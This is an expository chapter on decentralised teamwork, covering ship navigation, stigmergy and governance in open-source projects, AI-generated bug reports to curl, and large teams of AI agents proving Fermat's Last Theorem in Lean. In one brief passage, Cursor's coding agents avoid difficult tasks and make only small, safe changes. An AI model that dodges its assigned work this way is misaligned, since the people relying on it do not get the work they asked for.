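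The crew could also do parts of one another's jobs. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a set of notes on Hutchins's work, explains that the layout of the bridge lets senior sailors watch the others, help them and take over if necessary. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, which summarises an earlier Hutchins paper, says that this overlap in knowledge makes the team robust when one part fails. An organisation that trains each employee for a single narrow task may save money in normal times, but nobody can take over a colleague's work when the routine breaks down.

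Hutchins ran computer simulations of groups whose members had to interpret the same situation, and found that more communication could make a group do worse. A poor choice can spread, as it did among the simulated bees that copied dances without checking the site. On the *Palau*, everyone who worked on the sum left out the same term, so dividing the arithmetic more efficiently would only have given them wrong bearings sooner.

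The main weakness of local adjustment is that people tend to deal first with the problems they notice at once, such as being overloaded or waiting for a colleague. They may not notice that the work is wrong unless something shows them. The navigators routinely used the triangle to check the quality of every fix, but many offices have no such check. A claims department, for example, could settle into a smooth way of sharing files in which everyone assumes that someone else has checked the policy dates. Like ants on the long branch, its staff could keep to the arrangement simply because they were used to it.

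Where people look for a problem also affects whether they find it. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, studied how companies solved problems with new manufacturing equipment after it went into use. They found that different settings offered different clues, ideas and resources. An engineer might have to visit the factory floor to see what a written fault report leaves out. The plotter likewise found his clue by handling the lines on the chart, and the number he needed was at the helm.

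A solution found in one emergency may not suit the next. *Adaptation failures that cause error in technical organizations* examined 127 errors in engineering companies to see why learning from past mistakes had not prevented them. Some happened because the new situation differed from the old ones. In others, the learning was inadequate because of the conclusions individuals drew, the structure of the task, the tools or the wider organisation. Before making a team's successful improvisation the standard procedure, a manager would therefore do well to ask what problem it solved and to check its results as well as its speed.

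Improvising is also safer when there is a second source of information. In a gCaptain forum thread called *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a contributor says that Hutchins's description matches what he saw on Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987, but adds that another team would be plotting the ship's position by radar at the same time. The two teams could compare results, and the radar team could take over if visibility suddenly dropped.

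## Open-source software projects

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy, change and pass on. Volunteers and company employees have built the Linux operating system, the Python programming language and much of the software behind the internet this way. Many programmers who work together on such projects never meet, unlike the men on the *Palau*'s bridge, who could watch one another work.

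In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond contrasted "cathedral" development, in which a small closed group builds software to a plan, with "bazaar" development, in which anyone can work on whatever they like. The bazaar sounds like a swarm, and several researchers have used stigmergy to explain how it produces working software. But most projects also have maintainers with authority to accept or reject changes, and a termite colony has no equivalent.

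### One change, step by step

Howison and Crowston, in *Collaboration through superposition*, reconstruct how a security fix got into Gaim, an instant-messaging program, in the summer of 2002. The flaw was in a setting that let users type their own command for opening web links. A malicious link could exploit it to run other commands on the user's computer. Five people worked on the problem over about five weeks:

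1. On 20 July, a user reported the flaw.
2. A day later, a developer tried to diagnose it.
3. A programmer on the fringe of the project wrote a patch, which is a set of proposed changes to the code.
4. About three weeks after the diagnosis, the lead developer, Sean Egan, reviewed the patch and added it to the shared code.
5. Eleven days later, Egan adjusted the fix.
6. Two days after that, another developer rewrote it.
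7. The next day, Egan moved the new version to a separate branch of the code.

A project today would usually run automated tests before anyone reviewed the patch. Each test is a small program that runs part of the software and checks the result. A test for this patch might give Gaim a link containing a hidden command and check that the command does not run. If the patch passes the tests and the review, a maintainer merges it into the main version.

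| Step | What people respond to | Main way of coordinating |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A public report, addressed to nobody in particular | Trace |
| Patch | The report and the existing code | Trace |
| Automated tests | Checks that earlier contributors wrote | Trace |
| Review | Reasons for and against the patch | Argument |
| Merge | A maintainer's decision | Authority |
| Next person's work | The changed code | Trace |

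These labels are approximate. A bug report, like a heap of mud, has no effect until it is found, but the person who files it can also explain what went wrong and why it matters. A test works without discussion, but someone first had to decide what the software should do. A maintainer who rejects a patch usually gives a reason, which the contributor can dispute.

### The case for stigmergy

Four of the six steps work mainly through traces, which is why the comparison with termites appeals to researchers. In *Why is Open Access Development so Successful?* (2007), Heylighen argued that open-source development uses "essentially the same" mechanism. Someone uploads software, and a user who notices that something is missing or broken either fixes it or points it out so that someone else can. There is also positive feedback, because a good project attracts more users, who find more to improve. Heylighen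 notes the drawback that early luck may make one of two equally good projects take off and the other fail, as can also happen with ants on two equal branches.

Heylighen also distinguishes two kinds of trace. In direct stigmergy, the unfinished work itself prompts the next step, as a half-built pillar does. In indirect stigmergy, members leave a separate signal, as ants do with a scent trail. A bug list is an indirect signal because it is not part of the program. A long list makes it hard to tell which items matter. An unimportant bug report stays on the list until someone closes it, whereas an ant trail to a poor food source fades by itself.

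Elliott (2006), in *Stigmergic Collaboration*, suggests why large projects in particular would need traces. Groups of up to about 25 people can settle who does what by talking. Larger groups have too much to negotiate, so members coordinate through the shared work and discussion becomes secondary. This also lets people contribute without first getting to know one another. The figure of 25 comes from earlier research on groups that worked without technology, and Elliott did not test whether online projects change their behaviour at that size.

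*Stigmergic coordination in FLOSS development teams*, by Bolici, Howison and Crowston, provides more direct evidence from Gaim and a similar program called Fire (FLOSS stands for free/libre and open-source software). A Gaim contributor posted a patch for two bugs without any earlier discussion. A few days later, another developer posted a different solution with the comment "This looks much better", and Egan closed the bug report. Two Fire developers worked in a similar way on a feature for blocking unwanted contacts. One added some code and noted what was still missing, and the other supplied it four hours later. During work on file transfers, the developers changed Fire's code 31 times in 25 days without any recorded discussion.

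Code has an advantage over mud and most other shared materials because programmers can run it. A programmer who wonders whether a change will break someone else's work can test it on a private copy. This gives a quick answer without the need to ask a colleague, who may be in a distant time zone. It works best when each change has a single purpose. A huge contribution that does many things at once, known as a code bomb, takes others a long time to understand.

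Bolici and colleagues looked at 20 tasks on which more than one programmer had written code and found no recorded discussion between the programmers for 14 of them. They caution that the programmers also used private messages and chat rooms, for which no logs survive from the period, and may have discussed the work there. Programmers can also learn little from the codebase about what others are doing now or plan to do next, so two of them could spend a week fixing the same bug and discover the duplication only when both submitted patches.

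### Working alone, in layers

Most tasks in these projects didn't need coordination between programmers. Howison and Crowston examined 106 tasks that the Fire and Gaim developers completed during one release period of about 45 days in each project. For roughly 80% of the tasks, one person wrote all the code. For another 10%, one person wrote nearly all of it and someone else made small corrections. Only one task showed any sign of someone managing the work of two programmers.

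The developers still depended on one another, because each started from code that others had already written. Howison and Crowston call this superposition, after the way layers of rock build up. Each layer has to be useful when it is added, without relying on a promise of future work. They use the term "open superposition" in the final version of their article, published in *MIS Quarterly* in 2014.

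When a task was too big for one person, the developers usually put it off. Howison, who took part in BibDesk, a program for managing academic references, for more than four years, suggested that it let users subscribe to other people's online reading lists. The founder liked the idea and had already thought of it, but in 2003 it looked like too much work. By 2007, developers had improved how BibDesk grouped references, for reasons of their own, and most of what the feature needed existed. The founder added it alone that year and told the others it had been "much easier than I expected".

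Planned teamwork did less well. BibDesk's founder began a complete rewrite, version 2.0. The other developers agreed that the program needed one and that they should stop adding features to the old version. But the rewrite was not yet good enough for their daily work, so they went back to improving the version they used. The rewrite was never released, but by 2010 the old version had reached 1.5.2 and had most of the features planned for 2.0.

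Howison and Crowston explain this with a model of how a volunteer decides what to do with a free evening. In simplified form, a task is worth attempting if

value of the result × chance of finishing one's own part × chance that this leads to the result > value of doing something else

Suppose a big feature is worth 10 to a volunteer but needs a second programmer. The volunteer has an 80% chance of finishing one half, and the other person has a 50% chance of finishing the other, so the expected value is 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4. A smaller feature worth 6 that the volunteer can build alone has an expected value of 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. If an evening off is worth 4.5, the volunteer will build the small feature. But if the small feature includes the missing half of the big one, the big one becomes a job for one person, with an expected value of 10 × 0.8 = 8, and somebody will probably do it.

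This is a lot like a *Paralastor* wasp building its funnel, where each finished stage prompts the next. But unlike the wasp, the BibDesk developers could imagine the later stage. They discussed the reading-list feature, agreed it was a good idea and remembered it for four years, so when the code made the feature easy to add, the founder recognised the opportunity.

The method doesn't suit every kind of work. The conditions in Howison's slides on the theory include work that people can do in layers, low costs of making and distributing each version, and plenty of time. A bridge fails the first condition because drivers can't use it until it is finished. A company that has promised a customer a feature by June doesn't have time to wait four years for the feature to become easy to build.

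The evidence is also narrower than the number of papers suggests. Bolici and colleagues took the 20 shared tasks they examined from the same Fire and Gaim data. Howison and Crowston chose small volunteer projects without a foundation or much company involvement, so their findings describe open source in its least organised form.

### A small core

Larger projects rely heavily on a few people. *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development* (Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb, 2000) counted how many people did each kind of work on the Apache web server over about three years. Apache ran more than half of all websites surveyed at the time, and Fielding was one of its core developers. The three researchers added data on the Mozilla browser in *Two case studies of open source software development* (2002).

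| Kind of work | People involved | Share done by the 15 most active |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the code for any reason | 388 | 83% of changes, 88% of added lines |
| Changing the code in response to a problem report | 182 | 66% of changes |
| Reporting problems | About 3,060 | 5% of reports |

Only three of Apache's 15 most active programmers were also among its 15 most active reporters of faults. The project had a small team that wrote most of the software, a larger group that helped to repair it, and thousands of users who each reported a fault or two. Mockus and colleagues suggest that the groups differ in size because some jobs require people to know more about one another's work than others do. Someone adding a major feature has to know what the other developers are doing, while someone reporting a crash doesn't.

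In open source, a small group often does most of the work, though the proportions vary. *Revisiting the Applicability of the Pareto Principle to Core Development Teams* (2015) examined 2,496 projects on GitHub. It found that the rule that 20% of developers do 80% of the work failed in at least 40% of the projects, but that more than 88% had fewer than 16 core developers. A team of that size is below Elliott's limit of 25, so its members can still settle things by talking, while the hundreds of people around them coordinate mostly through bug reports and code.

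Apache's core had formal powers, which make the project harder to describe as a swarm than unequal effort does. Unequal effort alone would not rule out a swarm, since some members of a swarm may be busier than others. The Apache Group started with eight founders, and existing members nominated and elected new ones, usually after at least six months of contributions. Members could vote on any change and add code directly, while outsiders had to persuade a member to accept theirs. The group settled conflicts by a vote that required a minimum number of supporters. Under the Apache Software Foundation's present rules, a member who vetoes a code change has to give a technical reason, which others can dispute.

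Mockus and colleagues also report that the main difficulty with an Apache problem was generally choosing among several solutions rather than finding one. A patch that worked on its author's computer might fail on other systems or make a later improvement harder. Developers can't make such a choice from the code alone, because two solutions may both pass every test.

The Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, is too big for one core team to review, so its developers have divided it into subsystems, such as networking or a particular family of graphics chips, each with its own maintainers. A contributor normally emails a patch to the relevant maintainer and a public mailing list. If the maintainer accepts the patch, they add it to the subsystem's collection of changes, which may pass through a more senior maintainer before reaching Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and decides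 what enters the official version. Everyone who passes the patch on adds a line with their name to it, which leaves a record of who vouched for each change.

This chain looks like a company hierarchy, except that Torvalds can refuse a patch but can't order a volunteer to write one. Anyone who dislikes the decisions may also legally copy the code and start a rival version, known as a fork. Few forks of large projects succeed, because developers and users have to move to the new version too, but the possibility of a fork still gives maintainers a reason to explain their decisions.

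Python's developers replaced their system of government. Guido van Rossum, the language's creator, had the final say on changes for almost three decades, with the half-joking title "benevolent dictator for life". In July 2018, after a bitter argument over new syntax he had approved, he gave up the role and left the other core developers to decide what should replace it. Their competing proposals included a new single leader and a system without any central authority. In December they voted for an elected council of five, and early in 2019 they chose its first members, including van Rossum.

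Python's developers treated their own way of making decisions as a problem, compared alternatives and adopted a new one. Neither an ant colony nor a honeybee swarm can do anything comparable. Stigmergy explains little of this, because the developers needed to settle who should have authority, and they did so by debate and a vote.

### Do many eyes find every bug?

Raymond's best-known claim for the bazaar is "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he named Linus's Law after Torvalds. Heylighen repeats it approvingly, on the grounds that a large community brings many perspectives to each problem. The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. If each of n people who read a piece of code has an independent chance p of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices is

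1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1% chance each, 300 readers have a 95% chance of finding the flaw between them. Five readers have a 5% chance.

The claim can fail when few people read the code, even if millions use the program. It can also fail when readers' chances of spotting a flaw aren't independent, as the formula assumes they are. If spotting a flaw takes knowledge of cryptography that none of the 300 readers has, adding another 300 like them won't help.

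One famous failure was Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. This open-source library encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites but had only a handful of regular developers. A volunteer submitted a feature that did not check the stated length of an incoming message against its actual length. An attacker could send a short message, state that it was long, and receive other data from the server's memory, including passwords. One OpenSSL developer reviewed the change and missed the mistake. The flaw was in released versions for two years before researchers reported it in April 2014.

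After release, users found 2.64 defects per thousand lines of code added to Apache, compared with 0.1 to 0.7 in four commercial products. But the companies had tested their products as complete systems before release. Apache had no such stage, so its users in effect did the system testing. Before system testing, three of the commercial products had between 5.7 and 6.9 defects per thousand lines, more than twice Apache's figure. Mockus and colleagues add that Apache was probably used much more heavily than the commercial products, which would expose more of its defects.

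Having many developers can also weaken security. In a 2009 study of the Linux kernel in a version of Red Hat's operating system, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a security flaw as files changed by fewer. The number of developers did not necessarily cause the flaws, since files that many people change may be larger or more complicated. But people who change a file do not necessarily review the rest of it, and each may assume that someone else has.

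Raymond's claim is more convincing for bugs that users run into. A crash that happens only with an unusual printer will be found once a user has that printer, and thousands of users together own nearly every kind. Heartbleed produced no symptoms that ordinary users would notice, so somebody had to examine the right lines of code with the right question in mind to find it.

### Cheap reports and scarce judgement

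AI models have recently brought far more scrutiny to open-source projects. The effects are well documented for curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about them regularly.

In 2019 curl began paying bounties to people who reported genuine security flaws. By 2025 it was receiving many reports that people had generated with AI and not checked, and many of these described flaws that did not exist. In slides for a talk in early 2026, Stenberg put these problem reports at 30–70% of submissions and said this had not happened two years earlier.

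The curl team first tried to keep its bug-bounty programme open. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open source, Stenberg added a question asking whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the rewards would stop on 31 January, which he called an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting".

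A simple sum shows why rewards and AI combined so badly. It pays to send in a report if

chance of a reward × size of the reward > cost of writing the report

Suppose the reward is $1,000 and a careless report has a 1% chance of earning it. The report's expected value is then $10, which is far too little to justify two days of reading code but enough to justify two minutes with a chatbot. If maintainers take three hours to assess each report, they will spend an average of 300 hours on careless reports for each one that earns the reward. The effort of writing a report used to discourage people who had nothing to say, and AI removed most of that effort without shortening the assessment.

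Unlike a scout bee, someone hoping for a bounty has good reason to exaggerate. According to an explanation quoted by LWN, the hope of money is "why every report is labeled critical". An AI model can also make a bad report long, detailed and technical, so maintainers can no longer judge from these features how carefully the reporter investigated.

The bad reports then largely stopped, but the workload went up. The project had moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub, and returned to HackerOne in March. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes more and better reports from then on. According to a summary of the post, nearly all of them showed signs of AI assistance, and 15–16% were genuine security flaws. Stenberg told etn.se, in *New problem*, that the reports had improved mainly because of better tools, since HackerOne had changed almost nothing and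 many projects elsewhere had seen the same improvement.

By late May, the reports were arriving at more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024 and twice that of 2025, according to Stenberg's blog post *The pressure*, quoted by Willison (2026) in *26th May 2026*. Stenberg, who has worked on curl for nearly thirty years, was working longer hours than ever before, and his wife had become worried. The project relies so heavily on the judgement of a few people that one person's exhaustion could affect software on billions of devices.

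Even a good report usually doesn't reveal a security flaw. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, told the project's mailing list that the team received seven reports in one April week and confirmed one. Others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. A scan of curl by Anthropic's latest model listed five supposedly confirmed flaws. According to a post quoted by Tsai, the team accepted one, classed another as "just a bug" and rejected three because the documentation already described the behaviour. Deciding whether something is a flaw, a bug or intended behaviour requires knowing what curl is supposed to do.

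Apache had a similar proportion of useful reports in the 1990s, when 591 of its 3,975 problem reports (15%) led to a change. Few developers watched the report database, and the project relied on one or two volunteers to sort through it. Mockus and colleagues predicted that a project with a strong core of developers but too few outside contributors would fail because it lacked people to find and repair defects. Curl has the opposite problem, because so many outsiders report possible defects that its core developers struggle to assess them.

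Evidence about other projects is less systematic. An informal poll by Stenberg drew similar accounts from dozens of them, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, but maintainers with a problem may have been more likely to answer. Curl's figures concern security reports, whereas AI-written patches bring an extra worry. A maintainer who accepts one has to look after the code for years, possibly without help from a contributor who never understood it.

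Projects have adopted very different policies on patches made with AI. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over copyright, quality and ethical concerns. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, also refused them in 2025, because contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code and the legal position of AI output was unclear. Fedora, another version of Linux, allowed AI assistance that year but made the human contributor responsible for the result. Its reviewers may also use AI but may not leave the final judgement to it.

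A ban or a disclosure rule is hard to enforce, as curl's question about AI showed. Making contributors responsible works better for people who care about their reputation in the project than for strangers who will never come back. Maintainers can also limit how many open patches a newcomer may have, or ask for a test that demonstrates the problem. This shifts some of the checking to the person who wants the change.

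AI can take on some of the checking too. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, by Tsai, quotes a news story in which Stenberg says that over a hundred useful reports made with AI help have led to fixes in curl. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reports that the curl team itself uses four AI tools. These tools may miss some of the same flaws as the tools that write code, since different models' errors tend to overlap. A tool that finds more possible flaws adds to the queue unless it can reliably dismiss the false ones.

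Heylighen wrote in 2007 that programmers could give away software and charge for advice because information can be copied endlessly but an expert's attention can't. The scarcity of expert attention now also limits how much help a project can accept. Extra mud is rarely a problem for termites, because a worker can ignore a useless heap, but a maintainer can't safely ignore a report of a security flaw without first checking whether it is true.

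### Where the swarm comparison holds

Stigmergy explains how a stranger can find useful work in a project, do it without permission and leave it in a state that others can build on. It also helps to explain why projects can add features in an order nobody planned. In small projects like Fire and Gaim, stigmergy accounts for most of the programming. Those projects nearly fit the usual description of swarm intelligence, except that their members understand what they are building.

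Swarm intelligence explains much less about why the software is good. The differences between members matter more for that. A user may own an unusual printer, a programmer may understand encryption, and a maintainer may remember why an earlier attempt failed. Combining what they know is collective intelligence, and it depends on people who can weigh reasons and reject a plausible but bad change. Apache's core team could have written most of the server's code without the other contributors, but it needed them to try the server on thousands of different sites.

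Wikipedia shows a similar division between adding material and judging it. Rezgui and Crowston found that most edits to two example articles had no associated discussion, so editors may have been responding to the text alone. But discussion seemed to be related to an article's quality. An article's claims are harder to check than code, because nobody can run them to see whether they are true.

A project can use this distinction to decide what help to ask for. If useful tasks are going undone, clearer code and a better list of open problems may attract more contributors or AI agents. If patches and reports are waiting for review, more contributors will lengthen the queue, and the project would do better to train and pay reviewers.

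## Large teams of AI agents working on one project

Checking a stranger's patch can take a maintainer hours, which limits how much help an open-source project can use. For mathematical proofs, a computer can do most of the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. The same test applies to experts, beginners and AI agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has twice had a team of agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

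The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed a proof in about 1637, but Andrew Wiles published the first correct one in 1995. It was 129 pages long and relied on a great deal of earlier mathematics, most of which nobody had yet written in Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had led a community project to write a proof in Lean since 2024. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, congratulates Anthropic on finishing first. The agents had followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, while Buzzard was working on a more modern proof.

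### Eleven days in August

The first run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026, and Anthropic published the result in September. Dozens of agents took part, all running the same internal research model. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who set up the run, occasionally gave instructions, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics during the run except the one-line statement of the theorem, though the agents adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

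Several earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, adds that they duplicated work. An AI agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, and the finished proof ran to 13 million lines. Without a reliable shared record, an agent could not tell what the others had already proved.

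The agents succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia had designed. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain that it keeps the statement of each theorem separate from its proof:

1. An agent posts a statement, which nobody can change afterwards.
2. If the statement is too hard to prove directly, an agent writes a proof sketch. This is a proof that assumes several smaller statements, each of which becomes an open task.
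3. Other agents look up the open statements and either prove them or split them again.
4. Lean checks each proof against its statement. Once all the smaller statements under a sketch have proofs, the platform marks the larger one as proved.

When agents share a set of files instead, one agent's edit can interfere with another's, and a small change can force the computer to recheck everything that depends on it. Chen and colleagues say that large teams on other projects had to wait in a single queue to merge their work, much as patches wait for a maintainer.

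Fixed statements also let agents work out of order. Suppose a proof is a chain of ten lemmas, which are smaller theorems on the way to a larger one. Each relies on the one before and takes a day to prove. One agent needs ten days, but ten agents can finish in one day if they first agree on all ten statements, because the agent proving the tenth lemma can assume the ninth before anyone has proved it. At 10 pm on the last evening of the run, an agent proved the final open statement. Within seconds, the platform had marked everything that depended on it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

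This run succeeded after earlier attempts had failed, which suggests that the shared record was decisive. But nobody ran a controlled comparison, and the researcher who led the run had also designed the platform. The failed attempts contributed about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

### How copies of one model caught mistakes

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement matches the intended claim. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of a set of proved statements were judged faithful to the intended claim. On Prove2Me, a person therefore checks the main goal, its definitions and the key milestones, and the agents are free to invent the rest. To help the person check, an agent that has not seen the original claim translates the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares this translation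 with the original.

False lemmas are another danger, especially when agents work out of order, because several agents might build on a lemma that can't be proved. In the Fermat run, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the last morning, an agent found a counterexample to an approved lemma by calculating a case that the reviewer had argued was fine. That evening, after another agent objected, a reviewer rechecked a lemma it had passed, found that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side, and decided to post a correction.

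All the agents ran the same model. Two copies of a model can make different mistakes if one works on a problem by argument and the other by calculation, although repeated answers from one model often share blind spots.

After days of separate work, the copies also knew different things, as members of a human team do, so each had something of its own to contribute. On day 10, one agent handed another a step that it had labelled as taking weeks. The second agent finished it in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because a proof it had written earlier already contained the hard part in another form.

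Claude itself chose most of the excerpts these episodes come from. The episodes show that the agents could correct one another, but not how many false lemmas they missed or how much work those lemmas wasted.

The platform's own checks also had a gap, because they compared each proof only with the statements directly beneath it. In principle, statement A could rest on B while B rested on A, and both would look proved. The acceptance test therefore recompiled the whole tree elsewhere and checked for such circles, whereas no ant or termite inspects its colony's work as a whole.

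### One lead and 999 helpers

In November, Anthropic repeated the proof without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the work. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, written with four colleagues, describes the set-up:

1. People chose 60 statements for the team to prove, namely the final theorem and 59 milestones. They supplied the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first run had proved.
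2. They gave each of 1,000 agents its own virtual machine, with Lean and its main library, Mathlib, but no internet access. When about 100 agents had shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.
3. They made one agent the lead and told it to split the problem and assign the parts. They told the 999 helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask it about anything unclear.
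4. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work.
5. A helper wrote its proof on its own branch, which is a separate copy of the project's files, and tested it with Lean. It then asked to merge the proof into the main version, where an automatic grader checked it.
6. Other agents could then build on the merged proof.

Anthropic chose a database partly because it can handle a thousand agents writing at once. If two agents try to claim the same lemma, a database can accept the first claim and refuse the second, so they don't both spend an hour on it. Every agent's commands and file edits also had to pass an automatic safety check before taking effect.

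The team finished in 28.7 hours.

| | First run (August) | Second run (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text the agents wrote | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | Just under 2 million lines |
| Shared record | Prove2Me | Code repository and database |
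| Human direction during the run | Occasional priorities | None |

The second team succeeded without Prove2Me, so the platform was not essential, at least for a newer model with a head start. But both successful teams had a reliable record of what was proved and what was still open.

### Traces, commands and what the agents devised

The merged proofs, claims and notes in the November run were all traces. A gap in the main version showed what still needed proving, much as a half-built pillar prompts a termite to add to it. A claim in the database was a separate signal, more like an ant's scent, although it had an exact meaning and was used to keep other helpers away.

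The helpers took direction from the lead, whose assignments were commands. People had decided to have a lead and chosen which agent it would be, and they also controlled the goal, the milestones and the grading. The software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

The agents had to devise nearly everything between the milestones. There were more than 16 helpers for each statement (999 helpers for 60 statements), so the team had to invent smaller lemmas to keep all the helpers busy. The prompt contained no instructions on how to prove the theorem or how to organise the team beyond the two roles. Because the database was general-purpose, the agents also had to decide how to arrange their tasks and notes.

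The lead can't have supervised the helpers closely. If it had divided its 28.7 hours equally among them, each would have had about 103 seconds of its attention. It must have given many instructions in bulk or left helpers to work from the shared record, where a single note can guide hundreds of them.

The November team had a coordinator, which Beni's intuitive definition of a swarm rules out, and Anthropic calls it a team. The August team was closer to a swarm because any agent could pick up an open statement. However, a person sometimes set the team's priorities, and the agents exchanged objections and reasons, which insects cannot do.

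### Coding teams with and without planners

Cursor, which makes a code editor, first tried a team of agents with equal status. In January 2026 it reported that the agents had coordinated through a shared file, where each checked what the others were doing and claimed a task. A lock allowed only one agent to change the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. When Cursor removed the locks, the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

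Cursor then split the agents into planners, which studied the code and created tasks, and workers, which each finished a task without coordinating with other workers. This worked much better, and hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor was improving a product, not running an experiment, so it is hard to separate the effect of adding planners from the effect of removing the shared file. Some of the trouble came from the locks. A forgotten lock stays until someone removes it, whereas an ant's scent evaporates. Locks that expired unless their owners renewed them might have caused fewer delays.

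A team without a lead did succeed at Anthropic the following month. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, and the result could compile the Linux kernel. Each agent chose whichever task seemed the most obvious to do next and claimed it by adding a small file to the shared code.

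This worked while there were many separate tests to fix. It broke down on the Linux kernel, which the agents treated as one huge task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler compile most of the kernel's files and leaving a random selection for the new one. Different agents then ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again. As with Southwest's cargo handlers, sensible local rules led to a jam, and a person who could see the whole system cleared it by changing the conditions the members worked under.

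The compiler project shows that agents don't always need a lead. But 16 agents with a large set of tests had an easier coordination problem than hundreds of agents building a browser. When tests show clearly what is broken, agents need less direction from a planner.

### Products called swarms

OpenAI's Swarm toolkit, released in 2024, mainly handed a conversation from one agent to another. For example, an agent that greeted customers might transfer refund requests to an agent with instructions for refunds. Only one agent dealt with the customer at a time, so the process was more like transferring a phone call than like ants foraging. OpenAI replaced Swarm with its Agents SDK in 2025.

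Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, uses the name "Agent Swarm" for a feature of its Kimi models in which a lead agent delegates to as many as 100 helpers. For the January 2026 version, Moonshot trained the lead by trial and error but left the helpers' model unchanged. Early in training, a lead tends to do everything itself, so Moonshot rewarded it for starting helpers in parallel. The company gradually removed this reward so that the lead would learn to delegate only when it improved the result. Moonshot reported that jobs finished up to 4.5 times faster than with a single agent. The name is a poor fit because the main advance is the lead's skill at directing others.

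*Claude Code Swarms* uses "swarm" for a team lead with several teammates, each a separate copy of Anthropic's coding agent. The teammates can message one another, and when they finish a task they can claim the next from a shared list. The list releases a task once the tasks it depends on are done. Coordinating through this list is stigmergy, but a lead still creates and coordinates the team.

Other sources use "swarm" even more loosely. Swarms' *Claude Fable 5* is a tutorial for the Swarms software framework, which people can use to build a single agent as well as a group. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) applies the word to groups that develop roles and hierarchies, including 50 agents in Minecraft that treated the first name in their directory as their leader.

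So a buyer can't tell from the word "swarm" whether a product has a leader, whether its agents talk to one another, or whether more than one of them works at a time. These details affect how the product will fail. A leader that misunderstands the request may give every helper the wrong task, while agents that share a task list as equals may all leave the hardest item for someone else.

### Comparing teams with one agent on the same budget

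A team of agents usually uses more computation than a single agent, so it may do better just because it spends more. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure that allows for this, which they call collaboration gain:

Γ = the team's performance / the best performance of one agent with the same total budget

Suppose one agent solves 40 problems out of 100, one agent with five times the budget solves 55 by trying several approaches or checking its answers, and a team of five solves 60. Γ is 60 / 55, or 1.09. Teamwork added 9%, and the rest of the team's 50% gain over the first agent came from the extra computation. If Γ is below 1, the money would have been better spent on one agent. This measure is close to Leonard and Levin's definition of collective intelligence.

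Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made this kind of comparison on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Besides a single agent, they tested four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a program combines their results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents exchange messages as equals.
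- In a centralised team, messages go through a lead agent.
- A hybrid team has a lead, but its other members can also talk to one another.

The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Change compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 80.8% better with a centralised team |
| Searching the web | 9.2% better with a decentralised team |
| Planning in a crafting game | 39% to 70% worse, depending on the kind of team |

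These are relative changes. If a single agent got 30% of the tasks right, an 80.8% improvement would raise that to about 54%, and a 70% decline would lower it to 9%.

Financial analysis is easy to split up because one agent can study a company's sales while another studies its debts, and a lead agent can then combine the findings. Web searches benefit from agents that explore in different directions. Teams did badly in the planning game because each step depends on the ones before, and the agents used up part of a fixed budget explaining the situation to one another. Teams also did badly on office tasks that required many software tools, because splitting the budget left each agent with too little to use the tools well.

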